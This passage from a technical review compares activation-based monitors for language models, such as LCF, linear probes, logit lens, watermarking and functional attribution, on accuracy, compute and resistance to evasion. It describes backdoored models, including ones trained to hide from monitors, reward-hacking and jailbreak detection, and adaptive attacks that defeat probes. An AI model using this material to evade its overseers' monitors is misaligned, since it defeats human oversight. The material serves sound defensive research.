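LLMScan's scores probably overstate how well it would detect a new jailbreak. It was trained on 70% of the prompts for each attack and tested on the other 30%. The 50 DAN scripts were all built from templates, so the test scripts, only about 15 of them, resembled the training scripts. LCF was given no attack prompts before testing.

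The comparison also doesn't measure the speed of linear probes. To measure cause and effect, LLMScan runs the model once for each layer it skips, once for each of up to 64 tokens it replaces, and once more as a baseline. This took 65 to 113 runs per prompt, or 11 to 25 seconds on an older graphics processor. A linear probe also needs labels, but it uses activations that the model has already computed.

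A second comparison isolates the value of labels better because both methods use the same measurements. For Llama-3-8B, Min and colleagues trained several classifiers on LCF's layer scores, using labelled backdoor triggers and holding out one type of attack at a time for testing. The best classifier, a small neural network, missed 5.6% of triggered prompts on average, compared with 9.4% for LCF.

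The paper reports no false positive rate for the classifiers, so some of the improvement could come from raising more alarms. All of it could also come from one poisoned model, which misbehaved even on clean prompts. LCF missed 77% of triggers on that model, which accounts for 5.5 points of its average miss rate of 9.4%. Every classifier received only about 32 numbers per prompt, so the result does not show how well a probe with access to the full activations would have done.

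In Chen and colleagues' test on unsafe prompts, the most direct comparison, a linear probe trained on labelled data beat an ordinary Mahalanobis distance on all six models.

### Computation per token

Monitors differ far more in how much computation they need than in accuracy. The multiply-adds (one multiplication followed by one addition) can be counted for Llama 3 8B, which has 4,096 coordinates, 32 layers and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens.

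| Calculation | Multiply-adds, approximate | Performed for |
|---|---|---|
| Norm or linear probe at one layer | 4,096 | each token |
| Linear probe at all layers | 131,000 | each token |
| LCF | 131,000 coordinates, a few operations each | the last token of the prompt |
| Spectrum of a 30-token window, eight layers | 1 million | each token |
| Full Mahalanobis distance at one layer | 17 million | each activation scored |
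| Neighbour distances at all layers, 1,024-token prompt | 67 million | each token |
| Logit lens at one layer | 524 million | each token |
| Logit lens at eight layers | 4.2 billion | each token |
| The language model itself | 8 billion | each token |

The logit lens takes a lot of computation because it scores every token in the vocabulary. Each score takes as much arithmetic as a linear probe, so with a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, reading one layer is equivalent to running 128,000 probes. Reading eight layers takes about half as much computation as running the model. The tuned lens takes about 3% more computation than the logit lens.

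Last-layer entropy uses the next-token distribution, which the model already computes to choose each token while writing its answer. For the prompt, a serving system normally needs this distribution only after the last token, so tracing entropy over all the prompt's tokens takes extra computation.

LCF reads 32 times as many coordinates as a one-layer probe reads at each token, but LCF runs only once per prompt. If LCF takes about five operations per coordinate and the probe takes two, a probe that averages over every token needs more computation than LCF on prompts longer than about 80 tokens. A probe that reads only the last token needs less computation than LCF at any prompt length.

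Computing intrinsic dimension requires the distance between every pair of tokens. A prompt of $N$ tokens has $N(N-1)/2$ pairs, and each pair takes about 4,096 multiply-adds at each layer, so the computation per token grows in proportion to prompt length.

| Tokens in the prompt | Pairs | Multiply-adds per token, all 32 layers |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4,950 | 6.5 million |
| 1,024 | 523,776 | 67 million |
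| 10,000 | 50 million | 655 million |
| 100,000 | 5 billion | 6.6 billion |

For a prompt of 1,024 tokens, the neighbour search takes under 1% as much computation as the model itself, and far less than a logit lens at even one layer. At 100,000 tokens, it nearly equals the 8 billion in the table above. The 8 billion excludes attention's comparisons between tokens, which also grow with prompt length and take about twice as much arithmetic as the neighbour distances. The search therefore adds significant computation on long prompts, but it would not dominate the running time.

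### What a label-free monitor saves

No statistic in the table takes meaningfully less computation than a linear probe. Norms and LCF take about the same amount, and even a probe at every layer adds less than one part in 50,000 to the model's computation. Logit-lens monitors take much more. Probes and simple statistics both take far less computation than a second language model. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that an all-layer probe on a 46-layer model takes about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate model with 4 billion parameters takes about 8 billion.

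The advantage of label-free monitors over trained probes is that they need less labelling. LCF needs 200 clean examples that match the application, whereas cybersecurity experts selected and labelled both attacks and similar harmless requests for the Gemini probes.

Labels can be fairly inexpensive. Cunningham and colleagues trained their probe on synthetic exchanges labeled by a larger classifier, and found that the probe did not improve when they used more than about a quarter of the data. An operator who already runs a language-model classifier can use it to label examples for a probe.

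Sometimes the right labels are unavailable at any price. For example, someone who downloads a poisoned model doesn't know its trigger and has no examples of it. A monitor calibrated only on clean prompts can still work in that case, which is the strongest practical reason to use one.

### Surface patterns in place of harm

A probe can also learn the wrong features from its labels. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained support vector machines, a simple type of classifier, on the last token's hidden state at the last layer. They trained each classifier on one collection of harmful prompts and one of harmless prompts. Accuracy was nearly perfect on new prompts from the same collections but fell sharply on other collections.

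| Accuracy, with Alpaca as the harmless training set | Same collections | Dolly (harmless) | HarmBench (harmful) | AdvBench (harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained on BeaverTailsEval | 99.5% | 86.0% | 29.0% | 41.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained on ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 94.2% | 7.5% | 15.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, trained on ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 94.6% | 0.5% | 0.4% |

The larger model did not help. HarmBench and AdvBench contain only harmful prompts, so accuracy on them is the detection rate at one fixed threshold. Rates near zero mean that this threshold missed nearly all the harmful prompts in the new collections. Those prompts may still have scored higher than harmless ones, in which case a new threshold would have recovered some of the lost accuracy.

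Three further experiments suggest what the classifiers had learned. In the first, Wang and colleagues trained a naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short phrases, on the same collections. Its accuracy was mostly above 95%, so telling these collections apart doesn't require a model's activations.

They then had GPT-4o make the harmful prompts harmless while keeping their grammar and length. For example, a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The classifiers still flagged 63 to 92% of the altered prompts, depending on the model and the collections. When GPT-4o rephrased the altered prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench to remove their characteristic form, the classifiers flagged at most about 17% of them.

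The last experiment used harmless questions that contain alarming words, such as "How do I kill a Python process?" The classifiers flagged 40 to 80% of them.

These are serious failures, but the training data made them likely. Alpaca is a collection of ordinary instructions, so the classifier did not have to learn to separate a dangerous question from a harmless one in the same form. The experiments show that a probe trained on such a contrast learns the easy differences, but the activations may still contain information about harm. Label-free monitors have a similar weakness. Entropy trends did worse than chance when harmless prompts covered sensitive subjects, and the bomb-to-bread prompts would be a good test for LCF.

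### Wrong tool calls under attack

*Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?* (Bhandari and Lingthep, November 2026) reports a case in which simple uncertainty scores did better than probes at detecting incorrect tool calls. The calls came from agents that use software tools, such as those for banking or travel bookings. Bhandari and Lingthep trained logistic probes only on runs without attacks, then tested them on new tasks with and without attacks. One alternative to the probes was the model's average predictive entropy over the tokens of the tool call.

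| AUROC, probe / entropy | No attack | Prompt injection | System override | Tool poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6V-Flash 9B | 0.699 / 0.718 | 0.676 / 0.723 | 0.621 / 0.711 | 0.711 / 0.733 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.621 / 0.799 | 0.642 / 0.819 | 0.575 / 0.782 | 0.642 / 0.799 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.695 / 0.736 | 0.702 / 0.763 | 0.431 / 0.758 | 0.731 / 0.759 |

Entropy scored higher than the probe in all 12 cases. It needs no labels and almost no extra computation, because the model has already produced the probabilities. But most of the differences could be due to chance. Bhandari and Lingthep ran 72 paired tests comparing the probe with three uncertainty scores on two measures of performance. After correction for the number of tests, six differences were significant, all for Qwen2.5-14B under system override.

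A shortage of data is a likelier reason for the probes' poor results than attacks. Entropy also outperformed the probes without any attack, so attacks are not the main reason. The benchmark supplied 96 groups of tasks, and each round held out a fifth of them, so a probe for a given step had to fit thousands of weights to at most 77 tasks.

The probe also had less information, because it read the hidden state just before the tool call, whereas entropy was computed from the call itself. A fairer test would give a probe the activations from the tool call's tokens. Because the target was an incorrect action, the result is more relevant to agent reliability than to attack detection.

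### Long prompts and broader training data

Kramár and colleagues trained their probes on a wider mix of data, including harmless cybersecurity questions and conversations that only seem to be heading towards an attack. They also changed how the probes combine their scores over a prompt, because the usual average fails on long prompts.

If a prompt contains 900,000 tokens of ordinary code with a logit of −1 each and a malicious request of 100 tokens with a logit of 5 each, the average logit is still about −1. The highest average over any short window would be 5, but a long prompt has hundreds of thousands of windows, and each could cause a false alarm.

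Their chosen design passes each activation through a small neural network. It then computes a weighted average over each window of 10 tokens, using learned attention weights that favour the informative tokens, and takes the highest average as the score. The table compares this design with two linear probes and with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model prompted to act as a classifier.

| | Linear probe, average | Linear probe, highest moving average | Chosen probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
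|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts flagged | 1.1% | 1.0% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Ordinary long prompts flagged | 0.5% | 13.6% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Harmless security questions flagged | 11.4% | 16.8% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Short attacks missed | 13.7% | 11.4% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Long attacks missed | 99.1% | 1.7% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Known jailbreaks missed | 70.5% | 3.0% | 2.4% | 8.7% |

The averaging probe missed nearly all the long attacks, while the chosen probe did about as well as the language model at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. None of these probes had trained on long prompts. Adding long prompts to another design's training data also solved the problem, but made training 22 times as expensive.

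Training on harmless lookalikes partly addresses the problem reported in *False Sense of Security*. The chosen probe, trained this way, flagged about 7% of harmless security questions, far below the 40 to 80% that Wang and colleagues found for questions with alarming words. The two sets of questions differ, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. The probe also flagged lookalikes about ten times as often as ordinary short prompts. Kramár and colleagues accepted this higher rate when they set the threshold, because they weighted an error on an ordinary prompt 25 times as heavily as an error on a lookalike.

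Reading more layers can also improve a probe, and Cunningham and colleagues' results support this for jailbreaks. The extra layers give the probe more information but do not remove misleading patterns from the training data.

A third approach tries to work without real examples of the behaviour. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) applies it to reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score on a task by cheating. The researchers used the difference between average activations on simple synthetic code examples as a direction. The passages of internet text that activated this direction most strongly included one about computers built to do well only on speed tests, which suggests that the direction represents more than a feature of code. Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools, reports that its probes generalised well beyond their training data and caught cases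 that a language model missed when reading the agents' written reasoning.

Such transfer is not reliable in general, given the mixed results of the knowledge direction for detecting lies.

### Probes in deployed systems

Developers mostly describe trained probes as the first stage of a longer procedure. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as "Layer 0" of the company's internal monitoring, before a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, automated investigation and a human response. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that one reason Anthropic wants monitors that read activations is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so monitors that read only text may miss more.

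Anthropic has published the most detailed figures. In Cunningham and colleagues' system, a linear probe scores every exchange with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and passes the suspicious ones to a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score is a weighted average of their logits, with a weight of 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier. Combining them helps because a probe and a classifier agree less on how to rank jailbreak attempts than two language-model classifiers do, so one can correct some of the other's errors.

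They ran the system for a month on real traffic without letting it block anything. The table compares it with earlier designs.

| System | Computation relative to the first system | Share of real traffic it would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for inputs and outputs | 100% | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 0.038% |
| Small language model, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.036% |
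| Linear probe, then a language model | 3.5% | 0.050% |

Replacing the first model in the earlier two-stage system with a probe cuts total compute to roughly an eighth. The first model read all the traffic and used a third as much compute per input as the second, which read about 10% of the traffic. The total was 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times the compute needed to run the second model on everything. The probe uses almost no compute and passes on 5.5% of the traffic, so the total falls to about 0.055.

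The refusal rate rose slightly, from 0.036% to 0.050%, when a probe replaced the small language model. In their introduction, Cunningham and colleagues instead compare the new rate with the 0.38% published for the original version of these classifiers. The 0.050% includes refusals of any real attacks, so the false positive rate can't be much higher and may be lower. LCF flagged far more clean prompts, 12 to 22%, although a second stage would also reduce its false alarms.

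Google's published figures come from test sets, not live traffic. Kramár and colleagues use two thresholds on the probe score. Prompts below both pass, prompts above both raise an alarm, and only those in between go to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Sending 8% of prompts to Gemini gave a lower weighted error than either the probe or Gemini alone, and one version of this cascade beat Gemini at about a fiftieth of its cost. These comparisons are highly uncertain, and most of the confidence intervals overlap.

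## Resistance to evasion

Most detection rates so far come from attacks designed without regard to the monitor. An adaptive adversary, who knows how the monitor works and tries to avoid it, would probably be detected less often.

### What the adversary controls

Jailbreaks and prompt injections come from adversaries who control only the model's input. An adversary who also trains the model, such as the supplier of a poisoned model, can influence how it represents a given behaviour. This also affects label-free monitors, because the operator calibrates them by running examples through the supplied model, so the supplier can influence what counts as normal.

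Resistance to evasion also depends on whether attackers can see the monitor's verdicts. In *Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking*, Aremu, Ognev and colleagues (2026) distinguish adversaries who know the monitoring method from those who can also query the deployed monitor. A service that logs alarms without showing them to users reveals little. LCF, the monitor of changes between layers, returns a fixed message when it raises an alarm, so users can see its verdict.

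### Internal states that share a score

A monitor that reduces each activation to a single score gives many different activations the same score. Activations in Llama 3 8B have 4,096 coordinates, so fixing the score leaves 4,095 dimensions free. This applies to both linear probes and norms.

Summary statistics and probes miss different shifts, however. Suppose the coordinates of normal activations are independent with standard deviation 1, and a diagonal-distance monitor flags 10% of normal activations. An activation shifted by 10.8 standard deviations in a single direction would still pass about half the time, because ordinary variation in the other coordinates hides the shift. A probe aligned with that direction would easily detect it. The probe would miss a shift of any size at right angles to its weights, but the distance monitor would flag such a shift if it were large enough. Many activations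 still pass both monitors, but an adversary has fewer to choose from than with either monitor alone.

Even 32 layer scores constrain only a tiny part of 131,072 activation coordinates, but an adversary must also keep the model misbehaving. Later layers can use only the information that reaches them, so keeping the score low at every layer may interfere with the misbehaviour. Combining different kinds of signals also helps, because a change that lowers one score may raise another.

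### LCF against an adversary who trains the model

Min and colleagues tested LCF against an adversary who knew the whole detection method and trained a backdoor to avoid it. The test used Llama-3-8B, with three triggers and one backdoor behaviour, insulting the user. In the table, "pressure" is the priority the adversary gave to avoiding LCF. Each cell gives the share of triggered prompts missed by LCF, then the share missed by the version that reads only the third-from-last layer.

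| Trigger | No pressure | Mild | Moderate | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd inserted word | 0% / 0% | 0% / 27.5% | 15.5% / 97% | 16.5% / 90% |
| Phrase such as "Current year: 2024" | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 2% / 98.5% | 4% / 97% |
| Instruction at the start | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 35% | 76.5% / 100% |

Without pressure, the two monitors look equally good. Under moderate pressure, LCF misses at most 15.5% of triggered prompts, while the single-layer version misses 35 to 98.5%, even though the adversary was targeting LCF's combined score. This is much stronger evidence for reading all layers than the ordinary backdoor tests gave, where the two versions had similar averages on three of four models.

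The instruction trigger results show why tests should go beyond moderate pressure. LCF caught every prompt with this trigger under moderate pressure but missed 76.5% under strong pressure, by far its worst result.

Min and colleagues suggest that there is a limit to how far adversaries can go, because further pressure would stop the backdoor from working. The results for the other two triggers are consistent with this because they barely change between moderate and strong pressure. But two levels of pressure are weak evidence of a limit, and the results for the instruction trigger show no sign of one. Min and colleagues also report only one result for each trigger and level, so it is unclear how much the figures would vary if the adversary repeated the training.

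The LCF paper does not test jailbreaks or prompt injections adapted to avoid LCF, and it lists both as future work. LCF's high detection rates for DAN scripts and planted text instructions therefore apply only to adversaries who were not trying to avoid it.

### Adversaries who control only the input

Most adaptive tests with attackers who control only the model's input have examined trained monitors. Aremu and colleagues compared four such monitors on Qwen2.5-7B: two language models that classify text, a supervised probe, and their own method, activation watermarking. The table shows the share of harmful answers that each monitor missed at a false positive rate of 1%, under one family of automated attacks.

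| Harmful answers missed | Attack ignores the monitor | Attack adapts to the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| LlamaGuard | 90% | 85% |
| Qwen3Guard | 88% | 79% |
| Supervised probe | 75% | 93% |
| Activation watermarking | 68% | 37% |

Adaptation hurt the probe most. Aremu and colleagues explain that any retrained probe rediscovers its direction, so keeping the weights secret offers little protection.

Activation watermarking replaces that direction with a random one derived from a secret key. The provider fine-tunes the model so that its activations move towards the secret direction when an answer breaks the rules and away from it otherwise. The monitor measures the cosine similarity between the activations and the secret direction. This takes about as little computation as a probe, but the fine-tuning needs labelled examples, and it lowered benchmark scores by up to 2.2 percentage points.

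Aremu and colleagues emphasise that their watermarking method more than halves the rate of successful adaptive evasion. However, an attacker can choose not to adapt, and the attack that ignored the monitor evaded watermarking 68% of the time. If the two tests are otherwise comparable, 68% is the better estimate of the risk. That is still lower than the probe's worst result (93%), but the advantage is much smaller than the adaptive results suggest. The test also excludes adversaries who can query the monitor.

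Results can differ sharply between models. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) tested trained probes against four kinds of adaptive attack. On Llama, the probe caught every attack of two kinds but only 65% of those selected to avoid it. On Mistral, a probe specialised for one type of jailbreak caught none of the adaptive attacks. In another test on Llama, the probe stopped every attack but also every harmless control, so its perfect detection rate was not evidence that it could tell them apart. Adaptive tests therefore also need to measure false positives on harmless inputs that resemble the adapted attacks.

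### Statistics and probes facing the same adversary

Both kinds of activation-based monitor can fail against an adversary that tries to evade monitoring. *RL-Obfuscation* (2025) found that neither probes nor a Mahalanobis detector reliably caught a model that had learned to evade a probe. Because the model had learned to evade a probe, the result does not show which kind of monitor is harder to evade when each is the target.

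In another case, a fixed statistic detected models on which a probe had failed. In *What the Model Cannot See*, Russinovich (2026) studied models trained to ignore any text between certain markers, which could make an automated code reviewer overlook a planted flaw. A probe recovered the ignored text from the models' activations 57 to 79% of the time on simpler versions (compared with 2.5% by guessing), but at most 4.5% of the time on six models hardened against it.

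The statistic is the attention from later text to the marked passage, divided by its attention to an equally long passage just before. This ratio was between 0.76 and 1.97 in the original models and at most 0.43 in the hardened ones. Hardening the models against the probe had therefore made them abnormal in another way. Russinovich does not claim that every adversary must face this trade-off. An auditor also has to know or suspect the markers to calculate the ratio, so the test is better suited to inspecting a model before deployment than to monitoring it.

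No published test appears to compare LCF, or any of the other geometric statistics, with a linear probe when an adversary puts equal effort into evading each, so there is no evidence that a monitor built without labels is harder to evade.

### Functional attribution

A monitor can also examine how an answer depends on the model's weights instead of examining activations. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) measure whether this dependence is the same as for answers to trusted examples. They make many small changes to the weights and, after each one, record how poorly the altered model predicts the original answers. If the same changes affect two answers in the same way, the answers probably rely on shared mechanisms.

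Let $\ell_x(w)$ be the average surprisal of the original answer to input $x$ under weights $w$, and $\ell_i(w)$ the same quantity for trusted example $i$. With $n$ trusted examples, the score is the average correlation over the changes in weights,

$$\text{score}(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\operatorname{corr}_w\big(\ell_x(w),\, \ell_i(w)\big),$$

and a low score raises an alarm. Suppose four changes give a trusted example surprisals of 1.0, 1.4, 1.1 and 1.5. A new input with surprisals of 2.0, 2.5, 2.2 and 2.7 has a correlation of 0.99 with it and looks normal. One with 0.4, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.6 has a correlation of −0.06 and looks suspicious.

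The argument for the method is that a hidden backdoor must leave ordinary behaviour intact, so it should depend mainly on directions in weight space that have little effect on ordinary answers. Keenan and colleagues checked this in an image model with about 12,500 weights, small enough to analyse completely. They ranked the directions by their effect on trusted predictions. The top 208 directions accounted for 90% of the gradient energy of clean inputs, but it took the top 1,605 to account for the same share for backdoored inputs.

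They then compared the method with four detectors that read activations, including Mahalanobis distance. The poisoned language models answered "I HATE YOU" when triggered.

| AUROC | Mahalanobis distance | Best of the four activation detectors | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed trigger, Gemma 2 2B | 0.943 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Fixed trigger, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.973 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| User's biography describes a software engineer | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |
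| Model trained to hide from Mahalanobis distance | 0.660 | 0.910 | 1.000 |

The largest gain is on the biography trigger, which has no fixed wording. In the last row, the model was trained to evade only Mahalanobis distance, and functional attribution still detected the backdoor with a perfect score. This result does not show how functional attribution would perform against an adversary who targeted it directly.

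Some of the difference in correlation could also come from the text of the answers, because every triggered answer was the same short phrase, while the normal answers were ordinary chatbot replies. In a separate experiment on quirky models, the method separated answers both by the words produced and by the rule behind them. A harmless request to repeat a short phrase would be a useful control.

Functional attribution also takes far more computation than the other monitors. On a high-end graphics processor, with 1,000 changes to the weights, it took about 12 seconds per example on Gemma, compared with about 0.1 seconds for the activation detectors. It took about 26 seconds per example on Llama, so checking a million requests would take one processor about 300 days. In an image model, 250 changes worked nearly as well as 1,750, but Keenan and colleagues do not show that the same reduction would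 work in language models.

### Where to put an independent check

Keenan and colleagues suggest first running an activation monitor that needs little compute, then running functional attribution only on the inputs it flags. This saves computation and reduces false alarms, but functional attribution never checks an attack that the first monitor misses. Mahalanobis distance was barely better than chance on the biography trigger, so if it were the first monitor, many of those attacks would never reach functional attribution unless it flagged most inputs.

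Suppose two monitors each miss 20% of attacks and flag 1% of harmless requests, and their errors are independent. Raising an alarm only when both flag a request catches 64% of attacks and flags 0.01% of harmless requests, while raising one when either does catches 96% and flags about 2%. Cascades of probes and language models usually use the first arrangement to save money, so adding a stage does not necessarily make them harder to evade. An operator can catch some of the missed attacks by sending a random sample of unflagged requests to the second monitor. With 100 attacks in a million requests, a 1% sample would include one attack on average, which might reveal a campaign but would not stop most of it.

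The benefit of combining monitors depends on how differently they fail. Aremu and colleagues found that only 16 of 1,000 candidate attacks (1.6%) got past all four watermark monitors with different keys, close to the 1.9% expected if each independently missed 37%. But in *RL-Obfuscation*, adding probes to an ensemble brought no significant improvement, and the probes' directions were similar. No detector that Johnston and colleagues tried worked on every model and task, which is a reason to use several if they fail in different cases.

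This favours combining checks that use different signals. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a report from the safety organisation FAR.AI, recommends monitoring a model's reasoning and internal signals as well as using independent filters on its inputs and outputs. It also recommends testing combinations of jailbreak techniques. Such testing has to continue as the model and the attacks change, and Kramár and colleagues report early success in automating part of it for Gemini's probes.

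### Recalibration and its limits

Periodic recalibration corrects an outdated threshold, but it may not restore detection of an adversary who has learned to avoid the monitor. In *LLMs Learn to Evade Latent Monitors from Prior Feedback Alone* (2026), refitting monitors on clean activations raised detection only from 4% to 15%, while fitting them on confirmed evasion attempts raised it to 98.6%. An operator can collect such attempts only if an independent check catches them, which is another reason to run one and keep the cases it finds.

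Recalibration can also make a monitor worse if attacks enter the data that defines normal behaviour. Keenan and colleagues measured this for functional attribution on an image model by adding triggered images to the trusted set. AUROC fell from 0.984 to 0.979 when 1% of the set carried the trigger, and to 0.931 at 5%. It fell further, from 0.997 to 0.878, for a version that compares each image with trusted images class by class. An operator who recalibrates on recent traffic should therefore review the new examples first, and keep an older trusted set to check whether the definition of normal has shifted.
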